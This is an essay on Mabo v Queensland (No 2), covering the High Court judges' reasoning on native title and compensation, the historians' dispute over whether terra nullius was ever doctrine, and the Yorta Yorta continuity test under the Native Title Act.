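Eddie Koiki Mabo, Sam Passi, David Passi, Celuia Mapo Salee and James Rice began their claim on 20 May 1982, according to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Australia* (1992). The High Court asked the Supreme Court of Queensland to determine the facts. According to the Australian Dictionary of Biography, Queensland argued that the land became the Crown's property when the colony annexed the islands.

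In 1985, before the court had decided the facts, the Queensland Parliament tried to settle the case by passing the Queensland Coast Islands Declaratory Act, which declared that the Crown had held the islands since 1879 free of all other rights. If valid, the Act would defeat the plaintiffs' claim regardless of what they could prove about their gardens.

In *Mabo v Queensland (No 1)* (1988), a majority of the High Court held that Queensland's 1985 Act could not extinguish any native title the Meriam had. The Act conflicted with the Commonwealth's Racial Discrimination Act of 1975, which protects the equal enjoyment of human rights, including the right to own and inherit property. Under the Australian constitution, a valid Commonwealth law prevails over a conflicting state law. The judges had to assume for the purposes of argument that the Meriam had native title rights, so the decision allowed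 the case to continue without settling whether those rights existed.

Moynihan delivered his findings in November 1990. The High Court heard four days of argument in May 1991 and gave judgment on 3 June 1992. Eddie Mabo died between the hearing and the judgment. By the time of his death, he was no longer asking the Court to rule on particular plots, though David Passi and James Rice still were. The judges did not decide who owned those plots, because anyone with a competing claim was absent from the case. They ruled on the title of the Meriam people as a whole and left the rights of particular families to Meriam custom.

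### Justice Brennan's reasoning

Justice Gerard Brennan wrote the leading judgment, and Chief Justice Mason and Justice McHugh agreed with it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An Australian court cannot question the Crown's acquisition of sovereignty.
2. It can decide what that acquisition did to the inhabitants' property.
3. The cases that gave the Crown all the land assumed that the inhabitants had no settled law, and this was false.
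4. International law no longer supports treating inhabited land as terra nullius.
5. When the Crown acquired sovereignty, it took radical title, but it did not take beneficial ownership of land that people already occupied.
6. The inhabitants' rights therefore survived as native title, unless a valid act of government later extinguished them.

Radical title is an underlying title that lets the Crown grant land to others. Beneficial ownership is full ownership, with the right to use the land and keep others off it. *Brown* had held that the Crown had both from the start.

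Step 1 comes from an old rule that acquiring territory is an "act of state", which a country's own courts cannot review. The rule prevents conflict between judges and the government over which places belong to the country. Brennan doubted that Britain could have acquired Mer by occupation, even on the old justifications, because the Meriam were devoted gardeners living under some sort of government in 1879. But he held that an Australian court could not decide the question.

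At steps 2 and 3 Brennan had to deal with Justice Blackburn's ruling in *Milirrpum* that a colony's class was a question of law, which new evidence could not reopen. Brennan left New South Wales in the class of settled colonies and accepted that English law had applied there from the beginning, under what he called the "enlarged notion of terra nullius", which extended the term to inhabited territory. But he refused to let the same fiction decide who owned the land, because a court that knew the inhabitants had their own laws had no reason to keep a property rule that assumed they had none. The Yolngu had argued for much the same distinction before Blackburn in 1970.

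Brennan therefore gave the inhabitants of a settled colony the same protection for their land as the inhabitants of a conquered one. Even Lord Sumner, in *Southern Rhodesia*, had accepted that a conqueror is presumed to respect private property.

Step 4 relies on the *Western Sahara* opinion, which does not fit the Australian question very closely. The International Court of Justice was discussing how states acquired sovereignty in the 1880s, while Brennan needed a rule about property in Australia. He used the opinion indirectly, reasoning that Australian courts had treated inhabited colonies as uninhabited partly to keep the common law consistent with international law, and that this reason was gone if international law had abandoned the idea. He quoted the majority's paragraph 80, which protects only organised peoples, and Judge Ammoun's broader statement that terra nullius "stands condemned".

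The argument probably holds without the opinion. Step 3 shows that the old rule had a false premise, and Brennan also objected that the rule discriminated by race. He pointed out that Australians could now take complaints to an international body under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and said that the common law should not stay "frozen in an age of racial discrimination".

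Brennan had to do more than show that the land had owners in 1788, because earlier cases had also given reasons why the Crown must own it. One was that colonial land was the nation's patrimony, which governments sold to pay for administration and immigration. Brennan replied that the power to dispose of land for the public benefit is a political power, which a government can have without owning the land. Another reason was that vacant land belonged to the Crown by royal prerogative. He answered that Britain had handed control of this land to the colonies as a function of government, and that judges had never agreed on who was supposed to own it. The third reason came from feudal law and was harder for him to answer.

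### Keeping the feudal system

The feudal doctrine of tenure, under which every landholder in England holds land from the Crown, goes back to the Norman Conquest. Brennan noted that it was not universal even in Britain, since some people in Orkney and Shetland owned land without holding it from any lord. He kept the doctrine, though he thought it arguable that it had never suited the Australian colonies.

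Brennan's reason was the limit he placed on what judges may do. He thought the High Court could overrule a case that seriously offended equality before the law, but not if doing so would fracture "the skeleton of principle" that gives the law its shape. In his view, it also had to consider whether overruling the case would cause disturbance out of proportion to the benefit. Every title that comes from a Crown grant, including that of an ordinary suburban house, is a tenure. If the Crown had no title to the land in 1788, it is hard to say what it was granting. Lord Glenelg had rejected Lushington's opinion on Batman's purchase out of a similar fear for existing titles, but Brennan found a way to recognise the inhabitants' rights without putting those titles at risk.

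He did this by giving radical title a limited meaning. It allows the Crown to grant land to someone, who then holds it from the Crown, or to take land for its own use, such as for a post office. Until the Crown does either, radical title gives it no right to occupy a garden that already belongs to somebody. On an empty island, the Crown becomes the full owner immediately because there is no other owner. Tenure governs rights that come from a Crown grant. A Meriam family's rights come from Meriam custom, so the family does not need a grant.

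Brennan found support in some old cases. After the English conquest of Ireland, judges held in the *Case of Tanistry* (1608) that inhabitants whom the king received as subjects and allowed to stay on their land could pass it to their heirs without a new grant. Judges took a similar view of Wales in a 1674 case. In *Amodu Tijani* (1921), the Privy Council described native title in southern Nigeria as a burden on the sovereign's radical title. *Tanistry* is an awkward precedent because the judges struck down the disputed Irish custom of inheritance as violent and uncertain. Brennan acknowledged this and said that the common law had become less rigid since *Amodu Tijani*.

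Brennan also answered Blackburn, who had argued that the Yolngu clans' relation to their land was not property, partly because they could not give the land away. He held that if a community effectively keeps outsiders off its land, its interest must be proprietary, because "there is no other proprietor". Chief Justice Stephen had used almost the same words in *Brown* to give the land to the Crown.

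### Gardeners and hunters

The High Court could have ruled for the Meriam on narrower grounds, by holding that Mer was different from the mainland, without overturning the mainland cases. The Meriam farmed, lived in permanent villages and inherited individual plots, so they would have passed most of the tests European writers had devised.

Brennan considered distinguishing Mer from the mainland and refused. He would have had to ask whether the Meriam stood higher than mainland Aboriginal peoples on Lord Sumner's "scale of social organization". He thought that denying some peoples the capacity to own land on that basis discriminated by race or ethnic origin. Queensland had also framed its argument as a rule for every settled colony, so he could not answer it with facts peculiar to one island.

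This seems right. If the court had ruled for the Meriam because they were good gardeners, it would have brought the cultivation test back into Australian law. A mainland clan whose neighbours respected its estate could then have lost its claim because it hunted there, although the duke never lost his deer park for hunting in it.

A weakness of the broad ruling is that the judges laid down a rule for a continent in a case where all the plaintiffs were islanders and the findings of fact concerned Mer. Brennan had Blackburn's findings about the Yolngu, but no trial had examined most other mainland peoples. Deane and Gaudron relied on historical research, and concluded that clans across significant areas of the mainland had defined lands that their neighbours recognised. They did not estimate how much of the continent this covered, though they thought it could have been all of it. A defender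 of the ruling can reply that the judges did not award land to any mainland people. They decided only that such a people could bring a claim, which it would still have to prove.

Deane and Gaudron also described how settlers took the land. In 1804, Aboriginal people on the Hawkesbury River, near Sydney, told Governor King that they did not want to lose the few places left to them on the banks, where they got their food. They said they would not trouble the settlers if they could keep some land lower down the river. King thought the request just and promised to allow no more settlement there, but the promise was not kept.

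Deane and Gaudron called the dispossession "a national legacy of unutterable shame", and they gave a legal reason for using such strong language. People rely on rules of property when they buy land and build on it, so a long-accepted rule can gain a legitimacy that its original reasoning lacked. The two judges thought the rule of Crown ownership could not gain this legitimacy, because it had provided the legal basis for the dispossession. This reasoning addresses the argument from certainty more directly than Brennan's step 3 does, since a rule can be too well established to disturb even if its premise is false.

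### Compensation

Kenna's *Order Of The Court* lists the points on which all six majority judges agreed. The common law can recognise native title, and the people's own laws and customs determine its content and who holds it. The Crown can extinguish it by a valid act that shows a clear and plain intention to do so. But the judges disagreed about whether the Crown must pay for extinguishing it.

If the Crown had leased a Meriam family's garden to a trader in 1920, giving him exclusive possession, Brennan, Mason and McHugh would say that the lease ended the family's title and that the Crown owed the family nothing. In their view, the Crown would own the land outright when the lease expired. Deane and Gaudron would agree that the trader's lease was valid. But unless a statute had clearly authorised the Crown to take the land without paying, they would say that the Crown had wronged the family,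 which could sue for damages.

Deane and Gaudron reasoned that native title was a legal right that bound the Crown as well as everyone else. They cited a 1901 Privy Council decision that approved a New Zealand judge's statement that native title "cannot be extinguished (at least in times of peace)" without the occupiers' free consent. In the eighteenth century a dispossessed people could not have recovered damages, because the courts would not hear such a claim against the Crown. Parliaments later removed much of this immunity, though people still had to sue within a time limit.

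Justice Toohey, writing separately, also thought that extinguishing native title in this way was wrongful. Dawson did not think native title had survived, but he agreed with Brennan's side that the Crown owed no compensation. The judges therefore accepted, by four to three, that the Crown could extinguish native title without paying compensation, subject to the Racial Discrimination Act.

Brennan's position makes native title weaker than a settler's title. The Crown cannot take back a freehold it has granted unless a statute allows it to, and judges presume that statutes do not. Brennan held that this presumption does not protect native title, because the Crown never granted it. He instead required a clear and plain intention to extinguish native title. This protects less than it seems to, because he also held that a grant inconsistent with native title extinguishes it by its effect, whatever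 the officials intended. The officials might never have thought about the inhabitants at all, and it is hard to see how such a grant shows a clear intention to end their rights.

Brennan was also more willing than Deane and Gaudron to call native title property. They described it as a personal right, not an interest in the land itself, yet they protected it better. Their view seems more consistent with the rest of the judgment. If the Meriam's gardens belonged to them in 1879 as fully as a settler's farm belonged to him, it is odd that the Crown could give away the gardens without paying but not the farm. Brennan's view had an obvious practical appeal for governments that had been granting land since 1788, although the time limits on suing would have blocked many old claims anyway.

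### Justice Dawson's dissent

Dawson agreed with Brennan that the islanders' interests could continue after annexation, but thought they did so only if the new sovereign accepted them. The sovereign did not need to announce its acceptance, since leaving people undisturbed might be enough. Dawson relied on a series of Privy Council cases about India. One, decided in 1924, held that people in newly acquired territory could enforce only the rights their new sovereign had recognised, whatever rights they had held before.

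On this view, whether native title survived depends on what the Crown did, and Dawson thought the historical record was clear. The governors of New South Wales received minutely detailed instructions about granting land. The same instructions required them to treat the inhabitants kindly but did not mention any interest the inhabitants might have in the land. The government rejected Batman's purchase, licensed the squatters who grazed stock beyond the settled districts, and sold waste land under British Acts of 1842 and 1846 that assumed the Crown owned it.

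Some of the evidence pointed the other way. In 1848 Earl Grey, the colonial secretary, wrote that pastoral leases should not deprive Aboriginal people of their former right to hunt, and leases in Queensland apparently included a clause to protect their access. Dawson thought this came too late to change how the Crown had treated the land, and noted that squatters ignored the clause. Governors had also set land aside for Aboriginal people, but at their own discretion and not necessarily where those people had traditionally lived. Queensland inherited this body of law and applied it unchanged to the Murray Islands in 1879.

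Dawson's argument does not depend on terra nullius. Queensland law applied on Mer because the government expressly introduced it there, so he did not need to pretend that the islands were empty or that the Meriam had no law. A government can know that people own their land and still refuse to recognise their ownership. If the Crown did that, proving that the inhabitants had settled laws does not show that their rights survived. I expect a careful opponent of the decision to press this point, because steps 3 and 4 of Brennan's argument remain true but become irrelevant.

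He also objected to judges making the change. He conceded that there might not be much to be proud of in this history, but wrote that "a change in view does not of itself mean a change in the law". In his view, a new policy on Aboriginal land was a matter for governments. Parliaments can also set up a fund or protect particular farmers, which courts cannot do, and the Northern Territory Act of 1976 had shown that legislation could deal with land rights.

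Brennan's main reply was that Dawson's rule would "create or compound chaos". Under that rule, a family on Mer would have lost its garden to the Crown on 1 August 1879 without knowing it, and would have got it back only if officials later behaved in a way that amounted to recognition. Until then, nobody could have said whose garden it was. It is simpler to presume that people keep their property until someone validly takes it. *Amodu Tijani* supports this presumption, although Dawson read it as a case in which Britain had actually recognised the inhabitants' rights.

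Dawson's rule also left the islanders very insecure, because he described Aboriginal title as occupancy that the Crown permits and may end. In argument, Queensland's Solicitor-General considered a statute that made it an offence to occupy Crown land without a lease or licence. He did not claim that it covered the Meriam, but he conceded that if it did, the government could lawfully have driven them into the sea at any time since 1879. Brennan said that such a reading of the statute would be "truly barbarian".

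The two judges disagreed mainly about what to presume when a new sovereign says nothing about the inhabitants' land. Dawson's evidence is strong for the mainland, where officials plainly acted as if the Crown owned everything. It is weaker for Mer, where the government evicted intruders to keep the island for the islanders and a local court upheld their customary plots. This looks much like the silent acceptance that Dawson said could be enough. Judging by what he wrote about mainland reserves, he would probably answer that setting land aside for people is an exercise of the Crown's ownership and does not concede that the people own it.

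But the officials may have been wrong about who owned the land, and a sincere belief that the Crown owned it would not by itself have given the Crown title. Dawson can reply that a sovereign, unlike a private person, has the power to make itself the owner. Brennan accepted that the Crown had this power, but held that it had to exercise it, by granting the land or taking it for some purpose.

### What the order changed

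The High Court declared that the Meriam were entitled "as against the whole world" to possess, occupy, use and enjoy Mer. The declaration excluded two acres that the Crown had leased to missionaries, because the lease had extinguished native title there. It also excluded any land that Queensland had validly taken for administrative purposes inconsistent with native title. The court had not heard enough argument to decide whether this second exclusion covered the school, the hospital and other public buildings.

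The declaration left out Dauar and Waier, the two smaller islands, because the Crown had leased them to two outsiders in 1931 for twenty years to build a sardine factory. Under the lease, they could not interfere with the Meriam's gardens or fishing. By 1938 the factory had closed, and the islands later went back into the reserve. Brennan thought the lease, if valid, had extinguished native title on both islands despite the clause protecting the gardens. Deane and Gaudron thought it probably had not. The judges left the question for another case.

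The declaration also confirmed that Queensland could still extinguish the Meriam's title, as long as it did not break Commonwealth law. The ruling rejected the last of the four steps in the colonial argument, that becoming sovereign over the land made the newcomer its owner. It left the third step in place because no Australian court could reconsider how the Crown had become sovereign.

The Australian Dictionary of Biography credits the judges with upending legal principles that had lasted 204 years. The decision did overturn the Crown's claim to have owned all the land from the start, but it did not disturb land that governments had already validly granted. Brennan said that governments had granted or taken most of the country by 1992. On his account, native title had ended wherever they had granted a freehold or a lease, or built a road or a railway. It might survive in a national park,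 or on land that nobody had ever asked the Crown for. In 1993 the Commonwealth Parliament passed the Native Title Act, which, according to Founding Docs, enabled Indigenous people throughout Australia to claim traditional rights to unalienated land.

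## Whether terra nullius was ever the doctrine applied to Australia

Australians commonly describe *Mabo* as the case that overturned the doctrine of terra nullius. In *Challenging terra nullius*, the National Library of Australia calls terra nullius "the legal concept used by the British government to justify the settlement of Australia". But British officials did not use the phrase when they colonised Australia, and some historians and lawyers have concluded that the High Court overturned a doctrine that never existed.

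The dispute conflates three issues. Officials do not seem to have used the term "terra nullius", but they mostly seem to have used the same reasoning under other names, such as "desert and uninhabited" or "waste". The result in *Mabo* does not seem to depend on whether they did either.

### Where the phrase came from

In his 2007 article *The Genealogy of Terra Nullius*, Andrew Fitzmaurice traced the phrase's history and found it absent from the eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century record. In the 1880s, international lawyers arguing about Africa used a related term, *territorium nullius*, which adapted the Roman *res nullius* to land that had no sovereign they recognised. "Terra nullius" itself appeared occasionally in the 1890s, including in the 1899 arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. It became more common in the early twentieth century, when governments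 were discussing the polar regions. The French diplomat Camille Piccioni used it in a 1909 article about Spitsbergen, a group of Arctic islands that no state then governed.

The phrase reached Australia through Columbia University in New York. In 1938 a group of scholars there published a study of the ceremonies by which European states had claimed new territory. They defined terra nullius as "land not under any sovereignty" and applied the term to some inhabited land. The next year Philip Jessup, a professor of international law at Columbia, wrote to the Australian historian Ernest Scott to ask whether Australia had been terra nullius in this sense. Scott replied in print in 1940 that it had. He was mostly interested in the claims of rival European powers and scarcely mentioned Aboriginal people. His answer is not evidence of what officials thought in 1788, because he was applying a definition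 the Columbia scholars had written for their 1938 study.

Australian lawyers took up the phrase before most historians did. D. P. O'Connell, who taught international law in Adelaide, wrote in a 1965 textbook that Australia was treated as terra nullius because Aboriginal people were "held incapable of intelligent transactions with respect to land". In the late 1970s Paul Coe, of the Redfern Legal Service in Sydney, sued the Commonwealth for restitution and compensation. He challenged British sovereignty by arguing that Australia had not been terra nullius when the British arrived. In 1979 the High Court refused to let his claim go ahead, though Justice Lionel Murphy dissented and discussed terra nullius at some length. Soon afterwards the historian Alan Frost used the phrase in the title of an article about the founding of New South Wales.

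Fitzmaurice still considers the phrase relevant to Australia, because it grew out of the legal tradition Europeans were using to debate the justice of occupation when Britain colonised the country. But people often used that tradition to oppose colonisation, as Vitoria had. Before Cook sailed in 1768, James Douglas, the president of the Royal Society, which sponsored the voyage, advised him that the peoples he met would be "the legal possessors of the several Regions they inhabit" and that no European nation had a right to settle among them without their consent. Douglas was applying the rule that land belongs to its first occupants, which on his reading protected Aboriginal people from the British.

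### Reynolds and his critics

The historian Henry Reynolds made the phrase "terra nullius" famous with *The Law of the Land* (1987). He gave it two meanings, a country without a sovereign that Europeans recognised and a country where nobody owned any land, and mainly attacked the second. On his account, the British may at first have believed that Australia was largely uninhabited, but the law continued to rest on that mistake even though they soon learned otherwise. Reynolds wrote the book so that lawyers could follow its argument, and Justice Toohey referred in *Mabo* to its attack on terra nullius. Attwood's *The Law of the Land or the Law of the Land?* (2004) examined the book's effect on the law.

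Many readers therefore understood *Mabo* as the court's acceptance of Reynolds's history, and assumed that the judgment depended on that history being correct. In 2004 Christopher Pearson, a newspaper columnist, wrote that Reynolds had led the judges to imagine they were overturning terra nullius, when it had never been part of the law. Two years later the law professor David Flint suggested that farmers and miners who had borne the cost of the decision might have grounds to sue.

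David Ritter, a lawyer, had made the more careful version of this criticism in 1996, arguing that the High Court claimed to reject a doctrine on which no earlier Australian case had relied. The law reports support him on the wording, since the judges in *Brown* and *Cooper v Stuart* never used the phrase *terra nullius*. Even *Milirrpum*, the fullest examination of the subject before *Mabo*, rested on what Lavery calls the "Doctrine of Backward Peoples", the idea that more advanced peoples may dispossess less advanced ones.

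Ritter also argued that the first colonists had no legal doctrine on the matter, because they took it as obvious that Aboriginal people were barbarous and had no interest in land, and "no legal doctrine was required for what was axiomatic". This fits Governor Phillip's orders of 1787, which gave no reason for not asking the inhabitants' consent. But it seems unlikely that every educated person in Britain found the point obvious, since Douglas had taken the opposite view nineteen years earlier, as had the officials who instructed Cook to obtain consent.

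The historian Michael Connor, in *Error Nullius Revisited*, argues that terra nullius "had nothing to do with our colonial history". He thinks Coe found the phrase in the *Western Sahara* opinion and that Reynolds and others then applied it retrospectively to 1788. His evidence about the word is good. Neither colonists nor the courts used it, and the first edition of Australia's *Macquarie Dictionary*, published in 1981, left it out. When a historian asked colleagues on an internet forum in 2002 who had first applied the term to Australia, their suggestions included Vattel, the Dutch explorers and the Privy Council in 1889.

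Connor's checks on Reynolds's footnotes are more damaging. Reynolds cited three books for his first definition, and Connor found that only one of them, the Columbia study, used the phrase. That study had warned that it was adopting a special terminology. Another of the three, a textbook by T. J. Lawrence first published in 1895, called territory outside the family of nations *res nullius*. When Reynolds later quoted Lawrence, he replaced those words with "terra nullius" in square brackets. Connor also complains that the phrase now covers two separate ideas, land without a sovereign and land without an owner. The complaint is fair, since Scott used the phrase in the first sense and Reynolds mainly needed the second.

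Reynolds (2007), in *The Judges Judged*, shows that Connor was wrong about where the judges got the phrase, though he does not answer the criticism of his sources. When Justice Brennan first uses it, he cites Lindley's 1926 book on the acquisition of territory, and Toohey cites the *Western Sahara* opinion. O'Connell had applied it to Australia in 1965, and other lawyers did so in 1968 and 1979, all before any of the historians Connor blames. Reynolds adds that scholars regularly use modern terms for the past without being accused of inventing what they describe. An economic historian, for example, may discuss the gross domestic product of early New South Wales, although nobody in the colony had heard of it.

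That defence works only if the modern term refers to something that existed at the time. The colony produced goods whether or not anyone added them up, but a doctrine exists only if people hold it or act on it. So Reynolds has to show that officials and judges reasoned in the way the phrase describes.

### The reasoning under other names

The evidence that British officials and judges applied the doctrine in substance is strong from 1819, when the government's law officers classed New South Wales as "desert and uninhabited". Ford and Clemens showed how long the phrase "terra nullius" was missing from the archive, but they still write of a "terra nullius operation" by Barron Field, the judge in that year's tax dispute. The judges in *Brown* (1847) and *Cooper v Stuart* (1889) reasoned in much the same way.

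In 1979 Justice Harry Gibbs, who rejected Coe's claim, stated the rule behind these decisions, which was that the common law treated a country as settled if it "by European standards, had no civilised inhabitants or settled law". He later said he was puzzled to hear that *Mabo* had overturned terra nullius, which he considered "unknown to the common law". He was right about the phrase, but his rule let a court treat an inhabited country as if it had no law of its own, which is very close to what Brennan meant by the "enlarged notion of terra nullius".

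Connor comes close to conceding the point. He insists that Vattel discussed uninhabited land and "wandering tribes" in a vast territory as separate subjects, in separate sections, and that New South Wales falls under the second. But in that section Vattel argued that Europeans could lawfully settle land that such tribes did not constantly use. If New South Wales belongs there, a well-known book contained an argument for taking inhabited land thirty years before the First Fleet sailed, even though Vattel had no Latin name for it.

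It is much less certain whether officials relied on such an argument in 1788. Reynolds contends that they must have, because Britain in that century depended heavily on law and somebody had to decide before the fleet left whose law would apply in the colony. He says their plan was "securely anchored" in Blackstone, but the judgments he cites for this date from 1847 and later. According to Brett's *Reinventing Waste Land as a Colonial Legal Fiction* (2024), Blackstone entered the argument about New South Wales in 1819, in the dispute over taxes.

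Bain Attwood's 2020 book *Empire and the Making of Native Title* argues that in the first decades the colonial government saw no need to negotiate for sovereignty or land because it was well armed and faced no strong rival. Attwood thinks officials drew on legal ideas when they were useful. In his review *Bain Attwood on the not so terra nullius* (Honest History, 2021), Gareth Knapman objects that this does not explain why officials thought they could ignore the inhabitants. He points to Penang, an island off the Malay Peninsula that the British settled two years before Sydney. East India Company records described it as "uncultivated and uninhabited" as early as 1784, although people lived there. Penang was also considered as a destination for transported convicts.

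The Penang records show that at least some British officials were describing inhabited places as empty before Britain colonised Australia, but not that the men who planned the Botany Bay expedition thought the same way. Attwood's explanation may well be right for 1788, but legal reasoning could still have mattered later. A government may take land because it can, and its judges may work out a legal justification only when somebody asks for one thirty or sixty years later. When the Yolngu sued in 1968, that justification was a large part of the reason they lost.

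"Waste" is a poor translation of terra nullius, though it is the colonial term most often taken as one. In England, waste was uncultivated ground such as heath or common pasture. It had an owner, and villagers often had rights to graze animals on it. The jurist Edward Coke explained in 1642 that it was called waste because it brought the lord of the manor "little or no profit". Locke used the word differently, for land "left wholly to Nature" that anybody could acquire by farming it.

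The British Parliament's 1842 Sale of Waste Lands Act used "waste" in its colonial sense, for land the Crown had not yet granted or reserved. The Crown was in the position of the lord in Coke's manor. Brett points out that this conflicts with Locke's theory, under which the land would have belonged to whoever worked it and the Crown would have had nothing to sell. Officials did not have to pretend that the land was empty. The same Act allowed the Crown to reserve land for the "Use or Benefit of the aboriginal Inhabitants", in a list that also included roads, churches and burial grounds. Parliament plainly knew that Aboriginal people were there and treated their needs as something the Crown might provide for on its own property.

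The phrase "desert and uninhabited" settled which law applied, whereas describing land as "waste" presupposed that the Crown already owned whatever it had not granted. Neither is exactly equivalent to terra nullius, which in international law concerns sovereignty.

The British government did not apply this reasoning consistently either. An Act of 1834 described the land of the future South Australia as "waste and unoccupied". Two years later, the royal Letters Patent that founded the province stated that nothing in them would affect the rights of Aboriginal people to land they "now actually occupied or enjoyed". Instructions issued the same year barred the resident commissioner from selling such land until its occupants had ceded it to him, and required him to give the protector of Aborigines proof of each bargain. New South Wales passed laws against trespass on Crown land in 1833 and 1836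 that did not mention Aboriginal interests. The two neighbouring colonies thus had opposite rules on paper, but settlers took the land in both. This counts against Reynolds if he means that one doctrine governed Australia from the start, and against anyone who thinks the British could not have imagined that Aboriginal people had rights in land.

### What the judgment needed

Brennan's result depends on his point that the cases which gave the Crown all the land wrongly assumed that the inhabitants had no settled law. The old judgments and the trial findings about the Yolngu and the Meriam support this point, regardless of when anyone first wrote "terra nullius". Replacing the phrase throughout Brennan's judgment with "an inhabited country treated as uninhabited" would not change the order his reasoning leads to. Justices Deane and Gaudron paired the phrase with Lord Watson's 1889 wording when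 they concluded that the continent was not "terra nullius or 'practically unoccupied'" in 1788.

The judges did make historical mistakes. Brennan and Toohey both quoted a statement from the *Western Sahara* case that Vattel had "defined terra nullius", although Vattel wrote in French and never used the term. The mistake is embarrassing, but the Meriam people's claim to their land does not depend on it.

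Reynolds maintains that the judges' remarks on history were "strictly obiter dicta", or comments not needed for the decision. This is true of most of them, but Deane and Gaudron used the dispossession as a reason to overturn a rule on which people had long relied. Their argument requires that the dispossession happened and that Crown ownership gave it legal cover, and Ritter and Connor dispute neither. The history that could undermine the decision concerns whether the Crown's conduct showed a refusal to recognise native title. Justice Dawson examined that question, and the answer does not depend on the age of the term "terra nullius".

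Ritter's criticism does correct the popular account of what *Mabo* changed. The judges left the Crown's sovereignty intact, but people who hear that the court overturned terra nullius may think it found that British rule in Australia had no legal basis.

The argument about sovereignty continues outside the courts. In January 2025 *Australia is a shared history, not a conflict*, a column in The Spectator Australia, rejected the claim that terra nullius makes British settlement illegitimate, calling it "popular and misunderstood". The history of the phrase matters more in this argument than it did in *Mabo*, because terra nullius is a term about sovereignty and Coe had used it to attack Britain's sovereignty. But showing that nobody used the phrase in 1788 would not prove that Britain acquired the country lawfully. A tribunal applying the law of the time would have to decide what eighteenth-century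 states accepted as a good title to inhabited land, and whether Britain had one.

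## Proving an unwritten claim to land after Mabo

Since *Mabo*, Australian courts no longer presume that the country had no owners in 1788. They do not presume that any particular people owned any particular place either, so a people that wants a court to recognise its title has to prove it. If the proof fails, the land belongs to the Crown, as it did under *Attorney-General v Brown*. Sean Brennan (2026), in *Native Title in the Twenty-First Century*, describes a phase of "judicial retrenchment" in the High Court that began about ten years after *Mabo*. (He is a legal academic, not the judge who wrote the leading judgment.)

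### The Yorta Yorta claim

Under the Native Title Act 1993, a group applies for a determination, and the Federal Court decides whether native title exists over a defined area. If it does, the court also decides who holds it, what rights it includes and how those rights fit with other people's interests in the land. Section 223(1) defines native title as rights in land or waters that meet three conditions:

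1. Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people hold the rights under traditional laws that they acknowledge and traditional customs that they observe.
2. Those laws and customs give the people a connection with the land or waters.
3. The common law of Australia recognises the rights.

The Act's definition of native title does not mention 1788, and the Yorta Yorta argued that it concerns the traditional laws a people follows now. Their country lies along the Murray River, on the border between Victoria and New South Wales, where squatters arrived around 1840. The Yorta Yorta claimed only public land and waters. Their claim was the first to reach trial after the Act, and the hearing took 114 days.

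Justice Olney rejected the Yorta Yorta people's claim in 1998. According to the summary in the National Native Title Tribunal's *Yorta Yorta*, he found that the "tide of history" had washed away any real observance of the old laws and customs. Justice Brennan had used the same image in *Mabo* to explain how native title could end without any act of government.

The High Court dismissed the Yorta Yorta's appeal in *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria* (2002). Chief Justice Gleeson and Justices Gummow and Hayne held that a law is not "traditional" merely because parents taught it to their children. It must come from the rules of a society that existed before the Crown claimed sovereignty, and that society must have continued to observe its laws and customs since then, substantially without interruption. The judges defined a society as a body of people united by a shared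 set of laws and customs.

The claim failed mainly because the claimants could not prove continuity. Olney accepted that European settlement had devastated the population. In 1874 Daniel Matthews founded a mission at Maloga, where he suppressed Aboriginal languages and traditional practices. Olney found no evidence that people still observed their old way of life in Matthews' time. In 1881, 42 Aboriginal people, many of them connected with the mission, petitioned the governor of New South Wales for land. They wrote that the government and white settlers had taken "all the land within our tribal boundaries". Olney treated the petition as positive evidence, from Aboriginal people themselves, that they no longer followed their traditional laws. He regarded the claimants' practices in the 1990s as a genuine effort to revive a lost culture, but a revival could not meet the test of continuity.

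The petition seems weak evidence for his conclusion. People who ask a governor for land will naturally tell him that settlers have taken theirs, and these petitioners still wrote of tribal boundaries. Matthews almost certainly helped write the petition. The High Court replied that the claimants had submitted it as evidence themselves and had not disputed its accuracy at trial.

### The case for the test

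The three judges derived the test from the Crown's sovereignty. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. No Australian court can question the Crown's acquisition of sovereignty.
2. Once the Crown was sovereign, no other system could make new law that the courts would enforce.
3. The courts can therefore recognise only rights that already existed, along with the traditional rules for passing them on.
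4. Those rights depend on a living body of law, and they end if the society stops observing it.
5. Descendants who later take up the old rules are making new law, which step 2 excludes.

Steps 1 to 3 follow fairly closely from *Mabo*. A defender of step 4 can point out that native title has no fixed content. The holders' law determines who may fish a stretch of river and whose permission a visitor needs. If nobody has followed that law for a century, a court may be unable to say what the right is or who holds it.

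Both sides accepted that laws and customs could adapt significantly after 1788 and still meet the test, and the word "substantially" also allows for some interruption. A clan that replaces spears with rifles is still following its own hunting rules, but its claim is much more likely to fail if a missionary stopped its ceremonies for two generations.

### The peoples who lost the most

Step 4 is difficult to accept where colonists stopped people from observing their law. In their application, the Yorta Yorta described disease and killing, the removal of children, and bans on ceremonies and languages. These facts explain the gaps in their evidence of continuity, but they also helped to defeat the claim. Under this test, the descendants of the societies that settlers broke up most thoroughly can recover the least land. The Yolngu, who had no white residents on their land until 1935, would find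 the test much easier to meet.

Roman law did not count a farmer's time away from his fields against his title if he had left out of fear. His title came from a legal system that carried on without him, whereas a people's native title depends on law that the people must continue to observe. This difference, however, lets the Crown gain full ownership of land because colonists destroyed the law that had prevented this.

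Justices Gaudron and Kirby dissented. They thought a law could count as traditional if it originated in the past and later changes were adaptations in keeping with the people's own values. In the lower court, Chief Justice Black had similarly thought Olney was too restrictive about what is traditional.

The test may also lead courts to discriminate between Indigenous peoples by how traditional they look, as Strelein (2003) discusses in a comment for the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies. She notes that this matters most in the more settled regions. She also criticises the judges for using the Crown's sovereignty to deny that Indigenous societies have any continuing authority that courts could recognise.

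A Gomeroi-Kamilaroi scholar later rewrote the judgment from the standpoint of First Peoples' law, as *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v The State of Victoria*. She begins with her great-grandmother, who was removed from her country, so the family could not learn its language and culture. She thinks their connection to the country is not necessarily lost.

The government later asked the Australian Law Reform Commission to review the connection requirements, and the commission's *Defining the scope of the inquiry* mentions five reform options it had to consider. In 2015 the commission recommended that claimants no longer have to prove substantially uninterrupted observance.

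### What the evidence can establish

Few claimants have any written record of their law from 1788, so a court has to infer it from later evidence. Explorers and squatters described Aboriginal people in Yorta Yorta country in the 1820s, 1830s and 1840s. Olney drew the "compelling" inference from these accounts that Aboriginal people had lived there in 1788, but this did not establish whether they were the same families.

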